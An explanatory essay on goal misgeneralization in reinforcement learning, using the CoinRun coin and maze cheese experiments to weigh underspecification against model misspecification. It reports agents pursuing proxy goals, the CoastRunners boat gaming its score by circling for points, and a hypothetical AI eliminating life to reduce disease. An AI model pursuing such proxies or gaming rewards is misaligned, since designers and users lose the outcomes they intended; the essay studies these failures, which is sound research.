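# Goal misgeneralization in reinforcement learning agents as underspecification of the rewarded feature

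## The coin experiment and two ways a learner can go wrong

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the one its reward function rewards. In the standard example, researchers trained an agent in a simple video game to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it, as skilfully as before, and finished at the right-hand end. The researchers who first demonstrated the failure in deep reinforcement learning originally called it "objective robustness failure", and the present name dates from 2022. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), a study of over 100 ways of training maze agents, still defines the failure in much the same way.

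The cause of goal misgeneralization is less settled than its definition. One view is that training left open whether the coin or the end of the level earned the reward. Another is that the learner could not represent the true reward or had not allowed for it. These faults have different remedies, and telling them apart requires a few technical concepts.

### Rewards, policies and generated levels

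Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then changes, and a reward function written by the designers returns a number. The agent's rule for choosing actions is called its policy. In the games considered here, the policy is a neural network that takes the pixels on the screen as input and outputs a move. Training adjusts the network's weights to increase the return, which is the sum of rewards over an episode with later rewards discounted slightly. It does this by making actions that led to more reward more likely. In the coin experiment the discount was 0.999 per step, so a coin reached after 100 steps added about nine tenths as much to the return as a coin reached immediately.

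Training updates the policy using only the rewards for states the agent visited, without giving it access to the reward function itself. The rewards that function would have returned in other states have no effect on the weights.

An agent that plays one level repeatedly can memorize the moves. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced a game called CoinRun to measure how much agents do this. A character starts at the far left of each level and must get past fixed and moving obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. The level ends if the character touches an obstacle or after 1,000 steps. The levels are procedurally generated, meaning that a program builds each one from a number called a seed. With $2^{32}$ seeds, the supply of levels is practically endless. Cobbe and colleagues trained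 agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and then tested them on levels they had not seen. With fewer than about 4,000 training levels, their first network did substantially worse on the new levels than on the training levels, and the gap was still noticeable at 16,000.

The training distribution consists of the levels used in training and how often each kind appears. The deployment distribution is the equivalent for the levels the agent encounters afterwards, and any difference between the two is a distribution shift. Cobbe and colleagues' test involved no shift, because the new test levels came from the same generator as the training levels. Since that generator always put the coin at the far right, the benchmark, which was designed to detect agents that had memorized levels, could not detect an agent that had only learned to run right.

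### The coin and the cheese

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) ran the missing test in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used the version of CoinRun in Procgen, a suite of generated games that *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced. The agent received a reward of 10 for getting the coin and 0 for everything else. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. After training on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, the agent reliably reached the end of unfamiliar levels. Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at a random reachable spot, changed nothing else, and let the agent play without further training.

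The agent crossed the levels as well as before, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end. This happened across several training runs that started from different random weights.

The agent still picked up some coins, but a coin in the middle of a level often lies on the path to the end, so the raw score doesn't show whether the agent was seeking it. Langosco and colleagues therefore calculated how often a policy that treats the coin as invisible would miss it, and found that their agent missed it somewhat less often. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, a network with memory, and nearly 100 million training levels. Their agent earned nearly the same reward, averaged over ten training runs, whether or not the moved coin was visible. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that the standard agent scored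 3.63 percent above its baseline, and suggests that the whole margin could plausibly have come from avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck. Together, these results suggest that the agent is at most weakly drawn to the coin itself.

The second experiment uses a maze instead of a platform game. An agent drawn as a mouse has to find a piece of cheese. The original Procgen maze places the cheese at random, but Langosco and colleagues changed the generator so that during training the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the cheese was placed at random again, the mouse went to the upper right corner instead of to the cheese. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the task from scratch with the cheese in the top left corner, and their conventionally trained agents failed in the same way.

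Both experiments have the same structure. The intended goal is what the reward function rewards, which is reaching the coin in one experiment and the cheese in the other. A proxy goal, such as reaching the end of the level or the corner, calls for nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but not after deployment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues sort levels by whether pursuing the proxy goal earns less reward. If every best way of pursuing the proxy goal in a level is also a best way of pursuing the intended goal, training on that level gives no signal against the proxy. Levels where pursuing the proxy goal does lose reward are called distinguishing levels. The definition is deliberately asymmetric because training has to penalize the proxy, and a level that penalized only coin-seeking would not help. In the basic coin and cheese experiments, the training distribution contained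 no distinguishing levels, and the test distribution consisted almost entirely of them.

"Goal" here describes behaviour. Shah and colleagues call a goal consistent with an agent's behaviour in some setting if the agent does that task well there. Their definition doesn't require the agent to represent the goal internally or desire it, so more than one goal can fit the same agent. "Move right", "reach the end" and "get to the tall wall" all fit the CoinRun agent tolerably. How far observation can narrow such a list is a separate technical question, but for the coin experiment it's enough that "get the coin" fits badly.

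### Why this differs from losing competence

Machine-learning systems often do badly under distribution shift, mostly because they lose the ability to perform the task. Langosco and colleagues give an example of this capability failure in the slides for their conference talk. When they change the contrast of the screen in CoinRun, the agent can no longer play. In the moved-coin levels, however, the agent still jumps the gaps and avoids the monsters, so its skills have carried over, but it uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

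The difference matters in practice because an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can do worse than one with no skill at all. Shah and colleagues show this with an agent in a three-dimensional world that has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from episode to episode. In training, the agent often shared the world with an expert bot that knew the order, and it learned to follow the bot. When Shah and colleagues flipped the agent's view upside down at test time, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot and collected repeated penalties, even though it could observe its past reward. It scored far below an agent acting at random, which usually scores 0 or 1 in that world.

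Langosco and colleagues list two conditions for goal misgeneralization, which explain why it shows up in generated games. First, training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that work in new levels, rather than memorize sequences of moves that fail when anything changes. Second, some proxy must be correlated with the reward in training but not later. CoinRun met both conditions because its generator varied the rest of the level but kept the coin in the same place. The conditions are necessary but far from sufficient, since an agent trained on the same levels could have learned to chase the coin and earned the same rewards.

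### Two faults that share a name

The word "misspecification" turns up in two literatures with two meanings, and arguments about goal misgeneralization draw on both.

When people who train agents say a learner has gone wrong, they usually mean reward misspecification, in which the reward function rewards something the designer did not want. The classic example comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that was trained on this score, although its designers wanted it to win the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats, and never finished the race, but the agent scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

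The CoinRun designers rewarded the agent for reaching the coin, which is what they wanted it to do. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two failures by the agent's score on its reward function. An agent with a misspecified reward scores high while doing something unwanted, as the boat did. An agent with a misgeneralized goal scores low on the function that trained it, which happens to the coin agent when someone moves the coin.

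Whether the agent has misgeneralized depends on how the reward function scores levels that were not included in training. Suppose the designers had instead given a reward of 10 for reaching the end of the level. In the original training levels, every reward would have arrived at the same moment and in the same amount, so training would have produced the same agent. Under this reward function, that agent would be a complete success in the levels where the coin was moved.

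"Misspecification" means something else in statistics, where a model is a family of candidate descriptions of the world. The notebook page *Misspecification in Statistical Models* (2026) gives the usual definition: a model is well-specified if the distribution that generates the data is in the family, and misspecified if it isn't. A learner's model is therefore misspecified when none of the hypotheses available to it matches the truth, a condition learning theorists call non-realizability. This can happen even when the reward function is flawless.

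The notebook adds that one should rarely think a model is well-specified. No neural network contains an exact description of everything, so a model is nearly always misspecified in some respect. For misspecification to explain the coin agent's behavior, the agent's model would have to be misspecified with respect to the coin.

Underspecification is the remaining possibility, which neither meaning of the word covers. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, use the term for a training procedure that could return many different solutions that perform equally well on new data from the training distribution. Those solutions may behave very differently on other data, and nothing in the procedure favors one over another. They compare this to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations.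 Shah and colleagues apply the term to goal misgeneralization, writing that the feedback was underspecified rather than incorrect.

### One reward, two features

The comparison with linear equations can be made exact for the coin. Suppose a learner has to work out what earns reward in CoinRun, and describes each state by two features, "at coin" and "at end", each of which is 1 or 0. It estimates the reward as

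$$\hat{r} = w_c \cdot (\text{at coin}) + w_e \cdot (\text{at end})$$

and looks for weights that fit what it has seen. The true weights are $(w_c, w_e) = (10, 0)$.

In the original training levels, the two features are always both 1 or both 0, so the data give only one equation, $w_c + w_e = 10$, for two unknowns. The true pair satisfies it with no error, and so do $(0, 10)$, $(5, 5)$ and $(-10, 20)$. The weights are therefore not identifiable, meaning that no amount of this data could single out one solution, because more levels of the same sort would only repeat the equation. Once the coin moves, a learner that settled on $(10, 0)$ heads for the coin, while one that settled on $(0, 10)$ heads for the end. Which solution a learner settles on depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some solutions among those that fit its training data.

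One level with the coin away from the end resolves the ambiguity. At the coin, the reward is 10 and "at end" is 0, so $w_c = 10$. At the end, the reward is 0 and "at coin" is 0, so $w_e = 0$. Either observation, combined with the earlier equation, determines both weights. This matters because touching the coin ends the level, so an agent will rarely make both observations in one run.

Now take away a feature. This learner can register "at end" but has nothing for "at coin", so its only hypotheses are values of $w_e$. Suppose that 2 percent of levels have the coin somewhere else, and that the learner sees the end state of every level. There it finds a reward of 10 in 98 percent of cases and 0 in the rest. The best fit in squared error minimizes

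$$0.98\,(10 - w_e)^2 + 0.02\,(0 - w_e)^2,$$

and the minimum lies at the average, $w_e = 9.8$. The learner now rates the end of the level at 9.8 whether or not a coin is there, and it rates a coin in the middle of the level at 0. An average squared error of 1.96 remains at the end states. More data from the same mixture pins the weight ever more tightly to 9.8 and leaves that error untouched.

Moving more coins changes the best weight but does not fix the problem. With half the coins moved, the best weight is 5 and the error is 25. With all of them moved, the weight drops to 0. The learner then no longer values the end of the level, but it expects no reward anywhere, so it still has no reason to approach a coin.

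| What the learner can register | Coin always at the end | 2% of coins moved |
|---|---|---|
| "At coin" and "at end" | Any pair with $w_c + w_e = 10$, no error | Only $(10, 0)$, no error |
| "At end" alone | $w_e = 10$, no error | $w_e = 9.8$, with error that no data removes |

When the coin never moves (left-hand column), the learner that lacks the coin feature fits its data as perfectly as the learner that has it. The first learner's model is misspecified only when the problem includes levels of another kind. The dispute can exist because nobody can tell the two learners apart by their performance in the original training levels, and an agent that runs past the coin at test time might be either.

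A Bayesian learner, which assigns probabilities to its hypotheses in advance and updates them on evidence, is subject to the same two faults. The learner with both features is underspecified because every pair on the line $w_c + w_e = 10$ predicts the original training data equally well. Updating therefore leaves the pairs' relative probabilities unchanged, and the prior determines which pair is most probable. A Bayesian learner is misspecified when its prior gives the truth zero probability. Updating multiplies each hypothesis's probability by a factor that reflects how well it predicted the data, so a probability of zero stays zero. A negligible prior probability, one too small for any realistic amount of evidence to overcome, has much the same effect in practice, but what counts as negligible is a matter of degree and open to argument.

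A single learner can also have both faults, as a toy example from Shah and colleagues shows. An assistant learns to book flights by watching a customer, Alice, and fits weights to the cost, the number of stops, and whether the flight is at night. Alice's true weights are $(-1, -5, -3)$, so she dislikes all three, stops most of all. In the examples the assistant sees, every flight she picks is non-stop and every flight she turns down has a stop. A strong aversion to stops explains all of these choices, so they barely constrain the other two weights. The assistant may settle on $(1, -5, 2)$, which also fits every example but leads it to book Alice on expensive night flights. A few examples of Alice choosing between two non-stop flights would help correct this. But Shah and colleagues also point out that no setting of the three weights makes the assistant look for the fewest daytime flights,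 because it has no feature for them. If Alice had wanted that, more examples would not have helped.

The real CoinRun agent doesn't fit a formula like this. It learns a policy, and its hypotheses are the millions of possible settings of a network's weights, with features built up during training. But we can still use the test from the small example by giving the learner data in which the coin is away from the end of the level. Such data will fix the problem if it was underspecification, but not if it was model misspecification, because then none of the learner's hypotheses is correct.

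The test is more informative if the agent improves than if it does not. If the agent trains on some levels with moved coins and learns to pursue coins wherever they are, that rules out the explanation that its network could not represent the right policy. If the agent does not improve, the network may still be able to represent that policy. The levels with moved coins may have been too rare to matter, training may have stopped too early, or the policy may be very hard for training to find.

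Which theory is useful for the game agents also depends on which of the two faults they show. If the reward is underspecified, the relevant theories are identifiability, which concerns what data could settle, and inductive bias, which concerns what happens when the data settle nothing. These help little when the learner's hypotheses leave out the truth. Theorists then turn to best-in-class guarantees, under which the learner does nearly as well as its best available hypothesis, whether or not that hypothesis is true. The learner stuck at 9.8 fully satisfies such a guarantee and still runs past the coin.

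## The case that the rewarded feature was underspecified

Researchers who blame underspecification argue that seeking the coin and seeking the end of the level worked equally well in training, and that the coin agent happened to learn the wrong policy. They find no fault with its reward function or its network.

The idea of underspecification comes from supervised learning, in which a program learns to predict labels from labelled examples. It has an exact definition and a practical test in that field. Both also apply to game agents, though the test applies less well.

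### A tie that training cannot break

D'Amour and colleagues start from a function class $\mathcal{F}$, the set of all predictors that a given model could become. A training pipeline takes examples from a distribution $P$ and looks for a predictor $f$ in $\mathcal{F}$ with low risk,

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(X), Y)],$$

which is the average loss $\ell$ when $f$ predicts the label $Y$ from the input $X$. Engineers then check the result on fresh examples from the same distribution.

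Let $\mathcal{F}^*$ be the subset of predictors whose risk is close to the best attainable. The pipeline is underspecified if it could return many different members of $\mathcal{F}^*$. Even if $\mathcal{F}^*$ contains a predictor that relies on the right features, the pipeline can return a different one, because it compares predictors only by risk and they all have nearly the same risk.

This can happen even when the learner's model is exactly true. D'Amour and colleagues show it with a textbook epidemic model with two unknowns: the transmission rate $\beta$ and the number of days $D$ for which a person stays infectious. They generated the data from the model itself, which rules out misspecification, and then estimated $\beta$ and $D$ from the early case counts. Early in an epidemic almost everyone is still susceptible, so infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, and the counts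 determine little besides that difference.

The pairs $\beta = 0.3$, $D = 10$ and $\beta = 0.7$, $D = 2$ both produce a growth rate of 0.2 per day. Under the model's equations, the first epidemic peaks with about 30 percent of the population infected at once, and the second with less than 5 percent. D'Amour and colleagues plot two fits that match the early data identically but differ by orders of magnitude at the peak. The fit they got depended on the value of $D$ at which the fitting procedure started. Epidemiologists choose between such fits using other information, such as clinical data on how the virus behaves in patients.

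### The same tie between policies

The definition applies to CoinRun with a policy in place of the predictor, the average return over training levels in place of the risk, and fresh levels from the same generator in place of the fresh examples. $\mathcal{F}^*$ then includes policies that run right until they see a coin, then head for it, as well as policies that ignore coins.

Langosco and colleagues write that the mapping from state to reward is underspecified in both their CoinRun and maze experiments, and that goal misgeneralization is therefore unavoidable if the algorithm's inductive biases don't match the intended behaviour. Taken literally, this suggests that the agent works out a reward function and then acts on it, which the CoinRun agent may never have done.

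Shah and colleagues' general model does not require the agent to have a belief about what earned the reward. A learner chooses a function $f_\theta$ from a family with parameters $\theta$, based on its score on the training data. For a game agent, the function takes observations as input and returns actions. Misgeneralization becomes possible when two parameter settings, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, both score well in training but produce different behavior at test time. The learner's inductive biases and chance, such as the random initial weights, determine which setting it ends up with.

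Both versions concern policies that do well in training but need not be perfect, and real training stops short of the optimum. This makes underspecification harder to remove than in the two-feature example, where a single moved coin was enough to settle the weights. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider training that may produce any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return, with the return in each level scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If a share $\alpha$ of the training levels are distinguishing levels, a policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly loses at most $\alpha$ on average, because it loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level and nothing in the others. Training may therefore produce this policy whenever $\alpha \le \varepsilon$.

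Suppose one level in a thousand has a moved coin worth 10. An agent that ignores coins then loses at most 0.01 in average reward, a difference that noise in a training run can easily hide. The data are enough to determine the right answer, but the pipeline can't be relied on to find it. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave inductive bias out of the model, so the theorem gives no probability that training will go wrong.

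### Why the coin is unlike surgical ink

Learners also pick up misleading features when the best predictor on the training distribution has to use them. D'Amour and colleagues call this structural failure.

Their example is a network that diagnosed skin lesions from photographs and relied heavily on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. Because a doctor may have known things that the photograph doesn't show, the ink carried real information, and a predictor that ignored it would have scored worse in training. But the marks would be missing when the network was used, because it is supposed to help make the judgment that the ink records. The network could represent the pattern in its training data, so the problem isn't model misspecification either, but that pattern was the wrong one to learn.

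CoinRun would resemble the ink case if the game sometimes failed to draw the coin. The best training policy would then have to use the agent's position, which would provide information that the picture of the coin did not. In the actual experiment, the game always drew the coin, so a policy that located the coin and went to it lost no reward. The training objective therefore did not favour the proxy goal over the intended one.

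Fixing a structural failure means accepting a worse score on the training distribution, but D'Amour and colleagues argue that extra constraints on the learner should not require this tradeoff when the problem is underspecification. They report a preliminary example from a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records. Copies of the model relied on the time of day of the records to different degrees, yet a version trained without timestamps predicted equally well on ordinary test data.

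### What retraining reveals

If a misleading feature improves the training score, every successful training run should learn to use it, and predictors trained the same way should fail in the same way. If several solutions score equally well, a small accident of training may determine which one a run learns. D'Amour and colleagues test for this by retraining a model several times, changing only the random seed that sets such things as its initial weights, and confirming that the copies score nearly alike on ordinary test data. They then give the copies stress tests, which are inputs chosen to expose what a predictor relies on. Widely varying stress-test results are evidence of underspecification, especially if the small differences in ordinary scores don't predict them.

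Their case studies date from 2020 and use networks that are now outdated. In one, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, then a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies averaged 75.9 percent correct on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images was little help in predicting its accuracy on pixelated ones.

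Another of their case studies is closer to the coin example because it measures reliance on one particular shortcut, whereas pixelation doesn't show which features a classifier used. They trained 100 versions of the early language model BERT to rate how similar two sentences are, then checked whether the ratings associated occupations with gender. The versions did the task about equally well, with scores from 0.87 to 0.90, but the correlation between their ratings and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Some versions therefore used the gender stereotype much more than others, even though the task did not require it.

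The coin agent doesn't fit this pattern well. Langosco and colleagues saw it run past the coin across several training runs, and we would expect structural conflict to produce such a uniform failure. A skeptic could fairly say that the underspecification account's own diagnostic counts against it.

Variation between seeds shows that several solutions were available, but a lack of variation doesn't show that there was only one. D'Amour and colleagues call their method conservative because new seeds explore a small part of $\mathcal{F}^*$. A learner with a strong bias towards position could learn to go to the end of the level with every seed, even though coin-seeking policies earn exactly as much reward. The diagnostic is also less necessary in CoinRun, because the tie in reward follows from how the levels were built.

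The uniform result somewhat weakens the account. D'Amour and colleagues describe a pipeline that makes an arbitrary choice, but the choice doesn't seem arbitrary when the agent makes the same mistake in run after run. Underspecification explains why training could produce an agent that runs to the end. Explaining why training kept producing that agent requires a theory of inductive bias and evidence from game agents retrained under varied conditions.

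### A definition that takes a side

Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the model competently pursues the wrong goal and still has the capabilities needed to achieve the intended one. They consider a model capable of a task if someone could tune it to do the task well quickly relative to training it from scratch, and they call this definition provisional.

The capability condition excludes some learners from the definition of goal misgeneralization. If Alice had wanted the fewest daytime flights, the flight-booking assistant would have failed for lack of capability, because it had no feature for daytime flights. An agent whose network could not respond to coins would also be excluded, even if it ran purposefully to the end of the level.

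So under this definition, goal misgeneralization can't result from a network's complete inability to pursue the intended goal. This is a choice of terminology, and it leaves open whether the coin agent meets the condition. Langosco and colleagues require only that the agent earn little reward at test time while its behaviour looks goal-directed, and an agent that can't detect coins could also meet that requirement.

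### Was the task specified correctly?

Shah and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization can happen even when the specification is correct. They distinguish three objectives: the ideal objective the designers have in mind, the design objective they build into training, and the revealed objective that best describes what the system does. In CoinRun, the ideal objective is to get the coin and the design objective rewards getting the coin, so the two agree, but the revealed objective is to reach the end. With the racing boat that circled for points, the design objective differed from the ideal objective.

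This way of dividing the cases is now common. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates "goal misspecification", in which a developer or user gives the model an imperfect stand-in for the intended goal, from goal misgeneralization, which it illustrates with the coin agent. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call the coin agent's goal correctly specified because the agent is rewarded if and only if it collects the coin.

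The designers of an experiment choose the levels as well as the reward function. Whoever put the coin at the right-hand end of every level failed to convey that the coin was what mattered, and that is arguably a mistake in the specification.

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, would have counted the end-running agent's behavior as a specification failure. Their article uses "task specification" broadly, to include the choice of training environment as well as the reward. Four of them later co-wrote the 2022 paper by Shah and colleagues, in which "specification" means only the scoring function. The essay *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* takes the broad usage further. Here, "outer alignment" means that the training objective is a good proxy for what the designers want, and "inner alignment" means that the trained system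 pursues that objective. The essay argues that if any system could do well in training and badly in deployment, the training environment and objective were badly chosen. By this reasoning, the designers are at fault because the end-running agent is such a system.

The argument is valid, but it applies to too many failures. An agent that plays perfectly until someone changes the screen's contrast also does well in training and badly in deployment. So does an imaginary policy that plays perfectly in every training level and presses buttons at random everywhere else. If the test covers all possible systems, hardly any training environment could pass it except the deployment environment itself. The criterion is a reasonable statement of what a designer would need to trust a training score without knowing anything about the learner. It is much less useful for classifying failures, because it groups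 the coin agent, the contrast failure and the circling boat together.

*Outer vs inner misalignment*, an essay that compares several ways of drawing that distinction, proposes sorting failures by whether they come mainly from incorrect training rewards or mainly from inductive biases. The coin agent received no incorrect rewards, so its failure would be attributed to inductive biases. This classification is closer to the ordinary use of "outer" and "inner", but it understates the role of the training levels, because a bias towards position would have done little damage if position had regularly failed to predict the reward.

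Much of this dispute is about words. Both sides agree that every training reward was correct, that the training levels did not separate the coin from the end of the level, and that the agent learned to reach the end. They disagree about whether the levels count as part of the specification, but the answer doesn't change any prediction about the agent.

Bengio and colleagues add to the confusion by writing that goal misspecification is often due to "under-specification", meaning that a goal as people state it has several interpretations. For example, an AI system told to reduce the prevalence of deadly diseases could do so by eliminating all life. The paper attributes goal misgeneralization, by contrast, to training on limited data. The two problems are logically alike because in both the learner receives information that fits more than one goal.

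### Who has the missing information

The CoinRun and disease examples differ in whether a reward function already specifies the right answer. CoinRun's reward function covers levels with a moved coin, although training included none. Nobody has written a reward function that gives the right answer for every way of fighting disease, so a designer who wanted more data would first have to decide which answers are right.

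Some cases fall between these two, even in toy games. In a second maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They call a preference for the gem goal misgeneralization only if the agent was meant to collect lines. The training reward doesn't show whether it was, and a designer might have wanted it to collect yellow things.

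Even where the reward does settle which goal was intended, someone has to supply levels that distinguish that goal from the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose finding them automatically, using an adversary that chooses levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. If the agent ignores the coin, those will tend to be levels where the coin is away from its usual place, so the designer needn't know the proxy goal in advance. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the adversary must have access to such levels and that the reward must be reliable in them. They also note that real reward functions may go wrong in these corner cases.

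Outside a simulator, access to the levels is the harder condition to meet. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic and keeps booking restaurants during it, when she would rather make a video call. The absence of a pandemic was constant throughout its training, as were the absence of a major world war and, in rich countries, the low price of clean water. No designer will think of varying every such feature.

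The alternative is to build the information into the learner. D'Amour and colleagues recommend extra criteria for choosing among the members of $\mathcal{F}^*$, and stress that these must come from knowledge of the application. For CoinRun, a designer might favour policies that respond to objects over those that respond to places. The designer would be choosing an inductive bias deliberately, which requires knowing which kind of feature matters, but not which levels would reveal it.

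A learner could also keep several candidates and ask a person when the candidates disagree. Shah and colleagues caution that a learner that waits for all its candidates to agree may be too cautious to be useful, while one that averages them depends heavily on its prior. D'Amour and colleagues are also wary of averaging, because some members of $\mathcal{F}^*$ generalize poorly and the average is not guaranteed to beat a well-chosen member.

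How to divide this work is a decision, which the essay *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* describes as dividing responsibilities between the reward function and the training process. In its example, people feel that the designer of a narrow system shouldn't have to supply training data against kidnapping, and that the training process should handle it. For a general system, in the essay's view, the designer must address kidnapping. By that standard the coin is an easy case, because the designers knew exactly what they wanted and could have shown it by moving a few coins.

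All of these remedies assume that $\mathcal{F}$ contains a coin-seeking policy. The tie between the two goals in training does not guarantee this, because it depends only on the levels and the reward function and would hold even if the network could not have learned to go for the coin.

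## The case that the agent's hypotheses leave out the true environment

Researchers who blame model misspecification argue that a learner in a complicated world will rarely have the true environment among its hypotheses, so theories that assume it does are a poor guide to what happens when the world changes.

For the coin agent, the missing hypothesis could be a policy that its network cannot express, which experiments could test. It could also be the environment in which coins move. The second possibility makes the better argument, which comes from the theory of Bayesian learning.

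### What a Bayesian learner needs in order to find the truth

Joseph Doob showed in 1949 that a Bayesian learner finds the truth under fairly mild conditions. In the version in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), an unknown parameter $\theta$ determines how likely each observation is, and the learner starts with a prior over the values of $\theta$. If no two values produce the same distribution of observations, the learner's probability concentrates around the true value as observations accumulate, except possibly when the true value is in a set to which the prior gives probability zero.

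That exception can cover almost everything, because the theorem also holds for a learner whose prior is certain of a single value.

Underspecification violates the requirement that different hypotheses predict different observations, since "the coin pays" and "the end pays" predict the same rewards in the original training levels. Under model misspecification, the agent's prior excludes the true environment, so convergence on the truth is no longer guaranteed. The agent's own probabilities don't reveal this problem. As *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) points out, a Bayesian agent whose prior excludes the truth still expects to converge on it, and gives zero probability to the data that would prevent it from doing so. Adding a catch-all hypothesis for "none of the above" doesn't easily fix this, because someone would have to work out how probable the data are if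 none of the listed hypotheses is true.

### An agent smaller than its world

A prior is realizable if it gives the true environment at least some probability, a property game theorists call having a grain of truth. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, argue that an agent that is part of its world can't simply assume its prior is realizable. A fully detailed model of the world would have to include a fully detailed model of the agent, which would be as big as the whole agent. A Bayesian learner is supposed to start with many possible worlds and rule them out as evidence arrives, but an agent smaller than its world may not have room for even one that is exactly right.

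They contrast this with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives shorter programs more prior weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI itself, so it is more powerful than any environment it considers and avoids the size problem.

When the world contains other agents, assuming realizability can lead to a contradiction. If two rock-paper-scissors players could each predict the other better than chance, and both played to win, each would beat the other more often than not. Theorists avoid this contradiction with reflective oracles, which are hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. The oracle randomizes wherever a definite answer would create a paradox. Agents that use reflective oracles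 still need unlimited processing power.

But the size argument has gaps. Demski and Garrabrant allow that a small agent might hold a short, exact description of its world, such as the physical laws and initial conditions, without being able to work out what follows from it. The truth would then be among its hypotheses, but the agent couldn't compare it with observations as Bayes' rule requires. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a 2021 post about a learner that imitates a person, suggests that an agent can avoid having to contain itself by modeling the world outside its own computer, on the condition that the computer keeps working. As long as it does, this model is as good a candidate for the true one as any.

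The argument also applies poorly to CoinRun. Demski and Garrabrant's example of an agent without these problems is Alexei, a man playing a video game. He affects the game only through the controller, observes it only on the screen, and can hold all of it in his mind. The CoinRun agent is less clever, but it interacts with its game in the same way, and the game's level generator is an ordinary program. The agent's size doesn't show that it was unable to represent the truth about the coin. The argument is stronger for a robot in a house full of people who react to what it does.

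### Learning when every hypothesis is false

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied a Bayesian learner without assuming that any of its hypotheses is true. Let $p^*(x)$ be the true probability of observation $x$, and $p_\theta(x)$ the probability that hypothesis $\theta$ gives it. In the form in which *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025) restates the result, the posterior ends up on the hypotheses that maximize

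$$\sum_x p^*(x)\,\log p_\theta(x),$$

which is the average log-probability that a hypothesis gives to what actually happens. These are the hypotheses closest to the truth in a standard measure called Kullback–Leibler divergence. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved that the posterior also concentrates near the closest points in much richer models, which no finite list of parameters can describe.

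The hypothesis closest to $p^*$ in training can be far off elsewhere, because $p^*$ is the distribution that produced the learner's data. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* adds that the closest hypothesis may be wrong about the quantities a scientist cares about, and may not even give the best predictions.

A learner can also become certain of a hypothesis that plainly doesn't fit the data. In *Some Bayesian Finger-Puzzle Exercises* (2009), the data come from an equal mixture of two bell curves centred at $-1$ and $+1$, each with variance 1. The learner assumes a single bell curve with variance 1 and an unknown centre. It becomes certain that the centre is 0, even though the variance of the data converges to 2.

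If several hypotheses are equally close, the learner may never settle at all. Suppose it watches tosses of a fair penny, and its only hypotheses are that heads has probability $1/3$ or $2/3$. Neither is true. Each head is twice as probable under $2/3$ as under $1/3$, so it doubles the odds in favour of $2/3$, and each tail halves them. If the learner starts at even odds, then after any number of tosses

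$$\text{odds} = 2^{\,\text{heads} - \text{tails}}.$$

With a fair penny, the lead of heads over tails is a random walk whose standard deviation is the square root of the number of tosses. After 100 tosses, a lead of ten in either direction is not unusual, and it gives odds of 1,024 to one. After 10,000 tosses, the odds exceed $10^{20}$ to one about half the time. The lead still returns to zero infinitely often with probability one, so the learner will eventually abandon whichever hypothesis it is now sure of, and later return to it.

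If the penny really did land heads two thirds of the time, the lead would grow steadily, by about one for every three tosses. After 100 tosses, the odds would typically be several billion to one in favor of the right hypothesis. The learner uses the same arithmetic in both cases, so it is equally confident at any given lead.

The wandering learner even starts from the right answer, because at even odds it gives heads a probability of exactly one half. Once it has seen ten more heads than tails, it gives heads a probability of nearly two thirds. *Some Bayesian Finger-Puzzle Exercises* describes a version with the two bell curves, in which the learner's initial predictions match the data perfectly and learning makes them worse.

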